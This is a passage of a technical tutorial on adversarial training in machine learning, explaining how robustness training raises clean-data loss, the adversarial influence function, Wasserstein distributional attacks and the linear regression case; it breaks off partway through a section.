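# How adversarial training raises a model's loss on clean data, and what model complexity and randomised smoothing do to that cost

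## What adversarial training is and how its cost on clean data is measured

Adversarial training is a way of fitting a machine learning model so that small, deliberately chosen changes to its inputs do little harm to its predictions. In the early 2010s, researchers found that changing a photograph's pixels by amounts too small to see could often make an otherwise accurate image classifier put it in the wrong class. Adversarial training addresses this weakness by fitting the model to such altered inputs instead of the originals. The defence works to a useful degree, but the model usually does somewhat worse on unaltered inputs than one trained in the ordinary way. Years of work have not removed this drawback, and *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still lists the trade-off between robustness and accuracy on ordinary images as hard to handle.

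### Models, losses and training

A model here is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters and written together as $\theta$. A model with one parameter might predict a person's weight $y$ from their height $x$ as $\theta x$, with both measured as deviations from the average. A neural network for classifying images has millions of parameters; it takes in pixel values and returns a probability for each class. A model class is the set of all functions that one formula can produce as its parameters vary.

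A loss is a penalty for one prediction. For numerical targets it is usually the squared error, $(y-\theta x)^2$. Classifiers mostly use the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class, so it heavily penalises confident mistakes. Training searches for the parameters with the smallest average loss over a set of examples. The goal is a small average loss over the whole population from which the examples came, so people check the loss on separate examples that were not used in training.

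### Perturbations and the min-max problem

An adversarial perturbation is a vector $\delta$ that an attacker adds to the input to raise the loss. Its size must be limited, because an attacker who could change an image without restriction could replace it with another one. The largest allowed size is called the attack budget, and most papers measure size with one of two norms. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate.

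An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every pixel by the full amount, while an ℓ2 budget limits the combined size of the changes, which makes a big difference in high dimensions. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, stores each image as 3,072 numbers. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, set the CIFAR-10 budgets at 8/255 of the pixel range for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2. An attacker who shifts all 3,072 numbers by 8/255 moves the image an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget.

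The now standard statement of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They replaced the ordinary average loss with

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le r} \ell(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the population, $\ell$ is the loss and $r$ is the attack budget. The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem: for this input and these parameters, find the worst allowed perturbation. The minimum outside is the trainer's problem, which is to find parameters for which even the worst perturbations do little damage on average. The two alternate in practice. For each batch of images the training program takes several small steps that increase the loss, pulling the image back inside the budget whenever it strays out (a procedure called projected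 gradient descent, or PGD), and then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Mądry and colleagues used seven such steps on CIFAR-10.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the true maximum of the loss in a deep network. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around individual images, and the final losses clustered tightly. This is decent evidence that much worse perturbations, if they exist, are hard to find by following gradients. Linear models need no search. *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) explains that an ℓ2 perturbation of size at most $r$ can move a linear prediction up or down by at most $r\|\theta\|$, and that some perturbation achieves exactly that. An attacker can therefore move the prediction further when the parameters are large. For squared error, the attacker moves the prediction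 away from the target, and the worst-case loss is $(|y-\theta^\top x| + r\|\theta\|)^2$.

### Sensitivity

Two averages are now in play. The clean loss $L(\theta)$ is the average loss on unperturbed data, and the robust loss $L_r(\theta)$ is the average when each input gives way to the worst input within the budget. (Other authors write "standard risk" and "adversarial risk" for the same pair.) The parameters that minimise the clean loss are the clean optimum, $\theta_0$. Those that minimise the robust loss are the robust optimum, $\theta_r$. Deng, Dwork and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Robust Optimization via Adversarial Influence Functions*, defined the sensitivity of a model class, which they also call its adversarial cost, as

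$$S = L(\theta_r) - L(\theta_0).$$

Both terms are losses on clean data. The attack affects sensitivity only through its influence on $\theta_r$ during training, so sensitivity measures how much adversarial training raises clean loss, not how much robustness the model gains.

A case small enough to work by hand helps here. Let $x$ be a standard normal variable and let $y = x + w$, where $w$ is independent standard normal noise. The model predicts $\theta x$. Its clean loss is $1+(\theta-1)^2$, which is lowest at $\theta_0 = 1$; the remaining loss of 1 is noise that no model could predict. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, derived the robust loss for Gaussian data of this kind, and with a single input their formula reduces to

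$$L_r(\theta) = L(\theta) + r^2\theta^2 + 2\sqrt{2/\pi}\; r\,|\theta|\sqrt{L(\theta)}.$$

For $r = 0.1$ the minimum lies near $\theta_r = 0.917$. Adversarial training shrinks the slope because the attacker's perturbations change the output of a flatter line less. The clean loss rises from 1 to about 1.007, a sensitivity of 0.007, while the robust loss falls from 1.170 to 1.162.

Sensitivity cannot be negative when it is measured on the whole population. The clean optimum has, by definition, the lowest clean loss of any model in the class, and the robust optimum belongs to that class, so its clean loss must be at least as high. This holds for any attack, provided that both models come from the same class and their clean losses are averaged over the same population.

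The guarantee no longer holds when a model is trained on a finite sample, as it is in practice. Ordinary training then returns the minimiser of the average loss over the sample, which is generally not $\theta_0$, and adversarial training may land closer to $\theta_0$. Suppose that in the example above a small sample gives an ordinary slope of 1.2 and adversarial training lowers it to 1.1. The population clean loss drops from 1.04 to 1.01, so the measured cost is −0.03. If the sample instead gives a slope of 0.8 and adversarial training lowers it to 0.7, the cost is +0.05. Javanmard and colleagues showed that in linear regression, adversarial training improves the clean loss compared with ordinary training when there are fewer examples than parameters, and makes it worse when data is plentiful. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, saw the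 same reversal in the clean accuracy of neural networks, most clearly on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

### The second-order expansion

When the attack budget is small the two optima lie close together, and a simple approximation to sensitivity becomes available. Write $\Delta = \theta_r - \theta_0$ for the parameter shift and $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives of the clean loss at $\theta_0$, which records how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Then

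$$S \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top H\,\Delta.$$

With one parameter, this is half the curvature times the squared shift. In the worked example, the curvature is 2 and the shift is −0.083, which gives 0.007 again. The formula gives the sensitivity exactly here because the clean loss is a parabola.

A Taylor expansion around a point normally starts with the slope at that point times the shift $\Delta$. Here the expansion is around the minimum of the clean loss, where the slope is zero in every direction, so that term vanishes and the squared term is the first one left. For this step, Deng and colleagues require the loss to be twice differentiable. They also require $\theta_0$ to lie in the interior of the allowed parameters, because a minimum on the boundary can have a nonzero slope.

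Because the first-order term is missing, a little robustness barely raises the clean loss. Doubling the budget in the example to $r = 0.2$ roughly doubles the shift, to −0.173, but the increase in clean loss goes from 0.007 to 0.030, a little more than four times as much. As the budget shrinks, the increase shrinks much faster. With many parameters, the increase depends on the direction of the shift as well as its length. If two features of the data are near copies of each other, a model can transfer weight from one to the other with hardly any effect on its predictions, so even a long shift in that direction raises the clean loss very little.

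The formula requires the shift $\Delta$, and computing it exactly means solving the min-max problem. The adversarial influence function, which the next section derives, estimates $\Delta$ using only the clean optimum.

When Deng and colleagues apply the expansion to data, they compute both optima on a training set and average the curvature over a separate evaluation set. The parameters that minimise the training loss do not quite minimise the evaluation loss, so the slope of the evaluation loss at that point is small but not zero. The measured difference therefore includes a first-order term that their empirical formula leaves out. For linear models with squared error, the curvature is never negative, so their estimate cannot be negative, although the actual difference on evaluation data can be. Omitting the term is harmless when there are many examples for each parameter, but when there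 are few, the term can determine the sign of the difference.

### Loss, accuracy, and how good the model is

Most experiments on deep networks report clean accuracy rather than sensitivity. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the model classifies correctly. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, for example, a wide network's clean accuracy was 95.2% after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training, a drop of 7.9 percentage points.

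Accuracy and loss are related, but a given drop in accuracy doesn't correspond to a fixed rise in loss. Accuracy measures how often the model ranks the correct class highest, while cross-entropy loss depends on the probability it assigns to that class. A classifier that gives the correct class a probability of 90% on every image has a loss of 0.11, and one that gives it 60% has a loss of 0.51, though both are right every time. Loss can even rise while accuracy improves. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) describes a network whose test error on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with a hundred classes, fell from 29% to 27% late in ordinary training while its test loss rose.

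This gap matters because adversarial training changes how well a model's probabilities are calibrated. Croce and colleagues found that most classifiers trained against ℓ∞ attacks are underconfident, meaning they are right more often than their stated probabilities imply. The average mismatch between stated probability and actual frequency was 21% for the robust models and 4% for an ordinary one. Rescaling the probabilities after training removed much of the difference, but not all of it. The effect on calibration also depends on which models are compared. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reproduced an earlier finding that adversarial training *improves* calibration when it used a pool of models similar to the earlier study's, but found the opposite across a broad and diverse set. When models are as underconfident as those on the leaderboard, we should expect clean loss to rise more than the accuracy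 figures alone would suggest.

Fewer papers measure the loss directly. *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification* (2019) reports that standard adversarial training raised the loss on natural inputs by 39.9% on MNIST and 88.9% on CIFAR-10. Sensitivity is a difference rather than a ratio, so it may be small despite a large percentage increase if the original loss was tiny.

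The level of the clean loss or accuracy is a different matter again. In *Make Some Noise* (2022), one network architecture trained with PGD on CIFAR-10 had a clean accuracy of 91.25% at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, 80.71% at 8/255 and 62.11% at 16/255. None of these numbers is a cost until someone subtracts it from the accuracy of the same architecture trained ordinarily. (Differences between them are safe, since the baseline cancels: going from the smallest of these budgets to the largest cost 29 points.)

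The choice of baseline can greatly change the measured loss of clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models from the RobustBench leaderboard, few of which had been published alongside an ordinary counterpart, with several baselines. On CIFAR-100, their clean accuracy averaged 29.5 points below that of the best ordinary model of any design and 17.5 points below that of an ordinary model with a matching architecture. Only the matched comparison resembles sensitivity, which holds the model class fixed. Across the four leaderboard tracks, the matched gaps averaged between 3.5 and 17.5 points. Even these are approximate, because Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from published sources and had to substitute a related architecture for about half of the models. In two cases the robust model was more accurate than its baseline, by 0.4 points each. These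 cases don't contradict the argument that sensitivity is never negative, because they compare accuracies on finite data between models with different training recipes and sometimes different training data.

A model class can also have low sensitivity and predict badly, so low sensitivity is a reason to choose a class only if its clean loss is acceptable under ordinary training. For example, perturbations don't affect models that ignore the input and always return the same number. Their robust and clean optima coincide and their sensitivity is exactly zero, but their predictions are useless. The small networks that Mądry and colleagues trained against PGD predicted just as badly, because they collapsed into predicting one fixed class. Their sensitivity is large, however, because ordinary training could make the same networks accurate.

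### Two ways of stating the attack budget

Most papers fix the budget as a radius $r$ in the units of the data. Examples include the RobustBench budgets and the ℓ2 radius in Javanmard and colleagues' regression analysis.

Deng and colleagues instead set the radius to $\varepsilon$ times the average norm of the inputs, $r = \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\|x\|$, with the norm that the attack uses. On MNIST the average ℓ2 norm is 9.21, so $\varepsilon = 0.1$ means a radius of 0.92. The relative budget has the advantage that it does not depend on whether someone recorded the inputs in metres or centimetres. (Papers commonly write $\varepsilon$ for either quantity, which makes it easy to misread one as the other.)

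Choosing whether to hold $\varepsilon$ or $r$ constant is only a matter of units for a single dataset, but it affects comparisons across different numbers of features. The ℓ2 norm of an input with $m$ independent standard normal features is close to $\sqrt{m}$, or about 10 for a hundred features and 20 for four hundred. At a constant $\varepsilon$, the attacker's radius therefore doubles between the two cases. Since the increase in clean loss grows roughly with the square of the radius, this doubling alone multiplies it by four, which does not happen at a constant $r$. A claim that extra features make this increase larger or smaller therefore means little without knowing whether $\varepsilon$ or $r$ was held constant.

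### Noise and complexity

Random noise can replace an attacker's perturbations or be used alongside them. Noise training adds a random vector, usually Gaussian, to each input while fitting the model. Randomised smoothing uses noise at prediction time. A smoothed classifier labels many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label. A clear enough majority gives a certified radius, a distance within which the prediction provably cannot change. The two terms overlap in the literature. Deng and colleagues use "randomised smoothing" for a linear regression fitted to noisy inputs, which is noise training as defined here and involves no vote or certificate.

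"Model complexity" covers both the number of features a model uses and its capacity, which is the range of functions its class can represent. A linear model with a thousand features has many features but limited capacity, because it can represent only straight-line relationships. The number of features and the capacity may have different effects on how much adversarial training raises a model's loss on clean data.

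## How a small attack budget moves the fitted model

For small budgets, Deng and colleagues approximate the parameter shift $\Delta$ using the adversarial influence function, the rate at which the optimum moves as the attack budget grows from zero. They compute this rate from the ordinarily trained model and its data, without running the attack.

### The worst small perturbation

Take one training example $(x_i, y_i)$ and let $g_i$ be its input gradient, the vector of slopes of the loss with respect to each coordinate of the input. A tiny perturbation $\delta$ changes the loss by about $g_i^\top\delta$, and the attacker needs the $\delta$ that makes this product as large as the budget permits. Hölder's inequality puts a cap on it:

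$$g_i^\top\delta \;\le\; \|g_i\|_q\,\|\delta\|_p \;\le\; r\,\|g_i\|_q, \qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1.$$

The $p$-norm measures the perturbation, and the $q$-norm, its dual, measures the gradient. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual. The dual of the ℓ∞ norm is the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values.

The attacker reaches the cap with $\delta_i = r v_i$, where $v_i$ is a vector of size one that depends only on the gradient. Suppose the gradient is (3, 4). Under an ℓ2 budget, the best direction is along the gradient, so $v_i$ is (0.6, 0.8) and the loss rises by $5r$. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can move both coordinates by $r$, so $v_i$ is (1, 1), the signs of the gradient's entries, and the loss rises by $7r$.

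### Differentiating through the maximum

At the robust optimum, the average worst-case loss has zero slope with respect to the parameters. Working out that slope looks awkward, because any change in the parameters also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem, a result about functions defined as maxima, removes the difficulty. If the worst perturbation is unique, the slope of the maximum equals the slope of the loss with that perturbation held fixed. The perturbation is already the best the attacker can do, so small adjustments to it have no first-order effect on the loss. Therefore

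$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta_r,\, x_i+\delta_i,\, y_i) = 0.$$

Now expand this around the clean optimum and the unperturbed inputs:

$$0 \;\approx\; \frac1n\sum_i \nabla_\theta\,\ell(\theta_0, x_i, y_i) \;+\; H\Delta \;+\; \frac1n\sum_i M_i\,\delta_i .$$

$H$ is the matrix of second derivatives from before, usually called the Hessian. $M_i$ is the matrix of mixed derivatives, which records how the slope in each parameter changes when each input coordinate changes. The first sum is zero because $\theta_0$ minimises the clean training loss. Substituting $\delta_i = r v_i$ and solving gives

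$$\Delta \approx -\,r\,H^{-1}\Phi, \qquad \Phi = \frac1n\sum_i M_i v_i .$$

The adversarial influence function is $-H^{-1}\Phi$ when the budget is a radius $r$. Deng and colleagues use the relative budget $\varepsilon$, so their version is also multiplied by the average input norm.

$M_i v_i$ is the gradient, with respect to the parameters, of the input gradient's size $\|g_i\|_q$. So $\Phi$ points in the direction that makes the model's loss more sensitive to its inputs on average, and adversarial training pushes the parameters the opposite way. The inverse Hessian scales this shift, so the parameters move less in directions where the clean loss curves steeply.

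We can check the formula on the one-parameter example from the previous section, where $y = x + w$ and the model predicts $\theta x$. The input gradient has size $2|\theta|\,|y-\theta x|$. At $\theta_0 = 1$, the derivative of its mean with respect to $\theta$ is $2\,\mathbb{E}|w| \approx 1.596$ and the curvature is 2, so the optimal $\theta$ moves at a rate of −0.798 per unit of $r$. The formula therefore predicts a shift of −0.080 for $r = 0.1$, where the true shift is −0.083, and −0.160 for $r = 0.2$, where the true shift is −0.173.

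### The cost grows with the square of the budget

Putting the shift into the expansion of sensitivity gives

$$S \;\approx\; \tfrac12\, r^2\, \Phi^\top H^{-1}\Phi .$$

The model class and the data determine everything in the formula except $r^2$. In the example, the formula reduces to $0.64\,r^2$, which is about 8% too low at $r = 0.1$ and 15% too low at $r = 0.2$.

Because this formula contains the inverse Hessian, a push of a given strength raises the clean loss more along directions in which that loss is flatter. If the push has strength $c$ and the curvature is $\kappa$, the parameters move by $rc/\kappa$ and the clean loss rises by $r^2c^2/2\kappa$. A shift of a given length would raise the loss less in a flatter direction, but the attack fixes only the strength of the push, and the parameters move further where the curvature is smaller.

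The benefit of adversarial training is also second-order in the attack budget, so it is small when the budget is small. Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020) proved in *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems* that, for a closely related family of attacks, refitting the model brings no first-order gain in worst-case loss over keeping the clean optimum. In the expansion above, refitting lowers the robust loss by $\tfrac12 r^2\,\Phi^\top H^{-1}\Phi$ and raises the clean loss by the same amount. The two changes were nearly equal in the example at $r = 0.1$.

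### The older influence function

Frank Hampel introduced influence functions in robust statistics in the 1970s to study how far an estimate moves when bad data contaminates a small fraction of the sample. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought them to modern machine learning to trace a prediction back to the training examples behind it. Giving one example slightly more weight moves the optimum at the rate $-H^{-1}\nabla_\theta\ell$, with the gradient taken at that example. Koh and Liang also showed that changing the input of one example by a small $\delta$ moves the optimum by about $-\tfrac1n H^{-1}M\delta$. Adding this up over all $n$ examples, each with its own worst perturbation, gives the adversarial influence function.

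Koh and Liang's altered input stays fixed while the model refits, whereas the attacker in adversarial training responds to every change in the parameters. The same formula applies to both settings because of Danskin's theorem.

Koh and Liang used the mixed derivative to attack training data. They took an image network that distinguished dogs from fish, froze every layer except the last, and used the formula to make an invisible change to one of its 1,800 training images. After refitting, the network misclassified a chosen test image that it had got right before. This worked for 335 of 591 test images. The formula evidently finds small changes to training data that alter predictions, though only the last layer was refitted, so the fitted part of the model was an ordinary logistic regression.

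### What the derivation needs

Since the formula divides by curvature, the Hessian must be positive definite, meaning that the clean loss curves upwards in every direction at $\theta_0$. If the loss is perfectly flat in some direction, many parameter values share the lowest clean loss. Even a tiny budget can then move the robust optimum far from $\theta_0$, to whichever of these values has the smallest input gradients. This shift does not shrink with the budget, so there is no rate to calculate. Deng and colleagues rule this out by assuming strong convexity, which requires at least a fixed amount of upward curvature everywhere.

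They also offer a weaker condition that allows other valleys. The clean optimum must be the only global minimum and have positive curvature. It must also be well separated, meaning that all parameters beyond any given distance from it have a loss higher by some definite margin. Without that margin, the optimum can jump to another valley. Even with it, the budget may have to be very small to prevent a jump. Suppose one valley has a clean loss of 1.000 and an average input gradient of size 2, and another has 1.001 and 1. Their robust losses at budget $r$ are about $1.000 + 2r$ and $1.001 + r$. Once $r$ passes 0.001, the robust optimum is in the second valley, which can't be predicted from derivatives taken in the first.

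The weaker condition still assumes that training has found the global minimum, which Deng and colleagues concede is hard in practice. And if a linear classifier can separate its training classes perfectly, no finite minimum exists without a penalty on the weights, because larger weights always reduce the cross-entropy further.

The loss must also have three continuous derivatives. The derivation drops second-order terms in the expansion of $\nabla_\theta\ell$, which contain third derivatives of the loss. If the third derivatives are continuous and the inputs and parameters stay within a closed, bounded region, the dropped terms shrink faster than $r$. Many networks fail this requirement because they use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise, so their slope jumps at zero. Derivatives on one side of the jump don't show how close it is. Koh and Liang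 had this problem with a support vector machine, a classifier whose loss consists of two straight pieces, and their influence estimates were far too large. When they substituted a smooth curve that closely follows the two pieces, the correlation between estimated and actual changes in loss was 0.95.

Finally, the input gradient must be nonzero at every training example. Where it is zero, no direction is better than another to first order, $v_i$ becomes zero divided by zero, and the attacker's best move depends on the terms that the derivation discards. With squared error, the input gradient is proportional to the residual times the slope of the prediction, so it is zero at every training example if the model fits them all exactly, as overparametrised models can. In the one-parameter example without the noise $w$, the clean optimum fits perfectly, and the robust optimum stays equal to it until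 $r$ reaches about 0.8. At smaller budgets, any change in the slope would create errors for the attacker to enlarge, which outweighs the benefit of a flatter line.

With cross-entropy the gradient never reaches zero, but it is tiny on examples the model classifies correctly with high confidence. The formula is still defined for these examples, but it holds only for very small budgets, because the curvature of the loss soon matters more than the small slope as the budget grows. The worst ℓ∞ perturbation uses the sign of every coordinate of the gradient, so it is not unique if even one coordinate is zero.

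### Computing it

Inverting the Hessian directly takes a number of operations proportional to the cube of the number of parameters, which is impractical for a large network. Deng and colleagues point to two methods that Koh and Liang used instead. Both multiply the Hessian by vectors, which takes about as much computation as a gradient and doesn't require forming the matrix itself. Conjugate gradients, an iterative method for linear equations, uses these products to find the vector $z$ that solves $Hz = \Phi$. The other method rescales the loss so that the series $H^{-1} = I + (I-H) + (I-H)^2 + \dots$ converges, then estimates each successive term from one randomly chosen example. On a logistic regression for MNIST with 7,840 parameters, Koh and Liang got accurate answers from ten runs of 5,000 steps, fewer steps in total than there were training images.

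The adversarial influence function requires only one such solution, because $\Phi$ is a single vector. The estimated sensitivity is then $\tfrac12 r^2\,\Phi^\top z$. Since $\Phi$ is an average over examples, the central limit theorem gives a confidence interval for the rate.

*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) notes that the Hessian of an overparametrised network has many eigenvalues at or near zero and so has no usable inverse. The usual remedy, damping, adds a constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction. Many researchers also replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which leaves out the curvature of the network's outputs as functions of its parameters. *Steering by Influence* (2026) explains that this matrix has no negative eigenvalues when the loss is convex in the network's outputs, as cross-entropy is, so any positive damping makes it invertible.

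Deng and colleagues use damping for models that are not convex or have not finished training. They replace the loss with a damped quadratic approximation around the parameters training reached. Their theorem holds for this approximation but may not hold for the network itself. Damping changes a shift of $rc/\kappa$ to $rc/(\kappa+\lambda)$, which hardly affects movement along steep directions but nearly eliminates it along flat ones. In the undamped formula, flat directions account for most of the rise in clean loss, so the estimated sensitivity can depend heavily on $\lambda$, a constant chosen for numerical convenience.

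### Two tests of the formula

Deng and colleagues checked the formula against optima that they computed with PGD. In their first test they drew 500 inputs from a two-dimensional standard normal distribution, generated targets as $y = 2x_1 - 3.4x_2$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and fitted a linear regression. They divided the actual parameter shift by $\varepsilon$ and subtracted the predicted rate, then did the same for sensitivity divided by $\varepsilon^2$. Both errors fell towards zero as $\varepsilon$ shrank. They did not use extremely small budgets, because PGD finds each optimum only approximately and dividing its error by a tiny $\varepsilon$ would swamp the result. (As printed, their error measure for sensitivity leaves out the factor of ½, and with that omission it could not fall to zero. Since the plotted error does, this is probably a slip in the write-up.)

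Because the noise in this test is small, the first-order formula is accurate only for small attack budgets. An ℓ2 attacker with radius $r$ adds $2r|e|\,\|\theta\| + r^2\|\theta\|^2$ to the squared error of an example with residual $e$, and the formula includes only the first term. With these coefficients and this noise, the two terms are equal on average at $r \approx 0.04$, or $\varepsilon \approx 0.03$. With more noise, the formula would stay accurate at larger budgets.

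For the second test they used kernel regression on MNIST. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two inputs are. Kernel regression predicts the target for an image by adding up its similarities to the training images, each multiplied by a fitted weight. Deng and colleagues used the neural tangent kernel of a network with two layers of weights and ReLU units. If such a network is extremely wide and trains in small steps from random starting weights, no individual weight changes much, and the network behaves almost like a linear function of its weights. Gradient descent on squared error then leads to the same predictions as kernel regression with one particular kernel, which for images of length one is

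$$K(x,x') = \frac{x^\top x'\,\big(\pi - \arccos(x^\top x')\big)}{2\pi}.$$

This measure scores two images as similar when a training step on one would noticeably change the prediction for the other. Deng and colleagues averaged their results over ten random draws of 300 MNIST examples. The error again fell with $\varepsilon$, but it was larger than in the linear regression, which they attributed to the high dimension of the images.

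The two tests confirm the algebra but provide little evidence about trained deep networks. The kernel regression has 300 parameters, one for each training image, and a penalty on their squares guarantees a single minimum with positive curvature, so the theorem's curvature conditions hold by design. Any correctly calculated derivative would then pass a check that uses ever smaller budgets. A real network of finite width also learns its own features, and adversarial training can change which features it learns. The kernel's formula is fixed in advance, so the tests can't capture that change.

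### Attacks that share one budget across the data

So far every input has had the same limit. A distributional attacker has a single budget for the whole dataset and may spend more of it on some examples than on others. The usual way to measure the total is the Wasserstein distance, the cost of turning one distribution into another by moving its points. For a Wasserstein distance of order $u$, and ignoring the option of splitting a data point in two, the constraint is

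$$\Big(\frac1n\sum_i \|\delta_i\|^u\Big)^{1/u} \le r .$$

A higher $u$ penalises large individual moves more heavily, and in the limit $u=\infty$ the ordinary limit on each example returns.

Deng and colleagues extended their formula to this attack by assuming that the attacker uses the entire budget on the example with the largest input gradient. Their rate then contains the factor $n^{(1-u)/u}$, so they conclude that for $u>1$ more training data makes the optimum move less. The assumption is correct for $u=1$ but fails for larger $u$. For example, with $u=2$ and 100 examples whose input gradients all have size 1, an attacker who concentrates on one example can move it by $10r$, which raises the average loss by $0.1r$. Moving every example by $r$ uses the same budget and raises the average loss by $r$. The worst attack therefore spreads the budget across the examples, and the rate should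 not contain the factor in $n$.

Bartl and colleagues derived the correct rate for orders strictly between 1 and infinity. Write $s$ for the number that satisfies $1/u + 1/s = 1$. In the notation used here, their result is

$$\frac{d\theta_r}{dr}\bigg|_{r=0} = -\,H^{-1}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\|g\|^{\,s-1}\,M v\big]}{\big(\mathbb{E}\,\|g\|^{\,s}\big)^{1-1/s}} .$$

The sample size does not appear in the formula. Examples with steeper gradients receive more of the budget, in proportion to $\|g\|^{s-1}$. As $u$ goes to infinity, $s$ goes to 1, the weights even out and the formula reduces to Deng and colleagues' original. In the one-parameter example with $u=2$, the rate is −1 instead of −0.798, so allowing the budget to be reallocated makes the increase in clean loss 57% larger.

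Bartl and colleagues derived this result while studying decisions under an uncertain model, with applications including option pricing. Their theorem covers general probability distributions as well as finite samples, and it requires two continuous derivatives of the loss, where Deng and colleagues require three. The Hessian must still be invertible, and the input gradient must be nonzero except where the mixed derivative is also zero. They also showed that their rate equals the average change in Hampel's influence function as each data point moves along its input gradient, which connects it to the older theory. To test the formula, they simulated 2,000 observations with ten features and fitted a square-root LASSO, a penalised linear regression equivalent to a distributional attack with $u=2$. The predicted shrinkage of the ten coefficients closely matched the exact values.

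Sample size matters in their analysis because an optimum fitted to $N$ observations differs from the population optimum by an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt N$. If the attack radius also shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$, the attack shifts the parameters by a comparable amount, and the excess loss on new data depends on whether the two shifts add up or partly cancel.

Bartl and colleagues had only an upper bound on the second-order term in the expansion of the worst-case loss. Sauldubois (2026), in *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems*, derived it exactly, under a stricter requirement that gradients stay a fixed distance away from zero.

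### Evidence from neural networks

Researchers have examined the first half of the derivation, the attacker's gain at fixed weights, more directly on deep networks than the second half, the movement of the optimum. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, compared the first-order estimate of the worst-case loss with the loss under attack for wide CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, at ℓ∞ budgets from 1/255 to 10/255. They held the weights fixed, so they did not test how the optimum moves. Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, used the same expansion to design attacks with a shared budget and fine-tuned five RobustBench networks against them for up to 20 epochs. The networks became more robust to distributional attacks and kept their robustness to ordinary ones, though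 the gains were smaller for networks already trained on tens of millions of synthetic images. These results show that the expansion can guide training, but not that it can predict the final weights.

All influence functions share the second half, where the inverse Hessian converts a push into a shift, and their record on networks is mixed. Koh and Liang trained a small convolutional network on a tenth of MNIST, stopped before it converged, and used a damping of 0.01. The predicted and actual changes in a test loss after removing single examples had a correlation of 0.86. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, trained small networks with smooth activations on 8×8 images of digits and found that closer approximations to the Hessian consistently gave better influence estimates. This is encouraging, because a better Hessian might have made no difference if the theory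 were far enough off for networks.

For language models, the approximations are cruder and the results are harder to interpret. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-type models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical construction or fact, and checked whether influence functions picked out those sentences. The examples with high influence were relevant on average, but often lacked the construction or fact being tested. The paper also lists the assumptions that networks usually break, including positive curvature and training to convergence.

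Some researchers doubt that influence functions on networks predict the result of retraining. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) recounts an earlier finding that they instead approximate the result of adjusting a trained network for the changed data while penalising changes to its weights and outputs. If the same is true of the adversarial version, a damped estimate would describe a short adversarial fine-tuning of an ordinary network better than it describes adversarial training from scratch, which may end in a different basin of the loss surface.

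Sensitivity is also harder to estimate than the effects measured in these experiments. Most of them remove or reweight a few examples, while an adversarial attack alters every input at once. Hong and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that when whole groups of examples are removed, influence functions still rank the effects well but can be far off on their size. A good ranking is enough to find the training examples behind a prediction, but estimating how much clean loss will rise requires an accurate size.

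## Linear regression: why the cost depends on the residual

Linear regression with squared error avoids most of the difficulties that influence functions have with neural networks. The worst perturbation has an exact formula and the clean loss is exactly quadratic in the parameters, so we can calculate the true parameter shift and the true increase in clean loss, then compare them with the small-budget approximation. The shift and the increase both depend on the residuals, the errors that the best linear model still makes.

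### The exact robust loss

Write $e = y-\theta^\top x$ for the model's error on one example. Since an ℓ2 attacker with radius $r$ can push this error further from zero by at most $r\|\theta\|$, the robust loss is

$$L_r(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[(|e| + r\|\theta\|)^2\big] = L(\theta) + 2r\,\|\theta\|\,\mathbb{E}|e| + r^2\|\theta\|^2 .$$

The last two terms penalise large coefficients. When $r$ is small, the first of them dominates, and its strength is proportional to the average absolute error, because a given attack raises the squared error more where the model's error is already large. Adding 0.1 to an error of 2 raises the squared error by 0.41, while adding 0.1 to an error of zero raises it by 0.01. Adversarial training therefore shrinks the coefficients less when the model fits well.

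*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) gives the same formula for any norm, with the dual norm of the coefficients in place of $\|\theta\|$, so an ℓ∞ attack leads to a penalty on the ℓ1 norm. The paper also extends the formula to other convex losses. In linear classification, for instance, the attack subtracts $r$ times the dual norm from every example's margin, which is the model's score, signed so that it is positive when it favours the correct class.

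### How far the coefficients shrink

Let $\eta = y-\theta_0^\top x$ be the residual at the clean optimum. Suppose that the features have mean zero, are uncorrelated and all have variance $\sigma_x^2$. The clean loss then rises equally fast in every direction:

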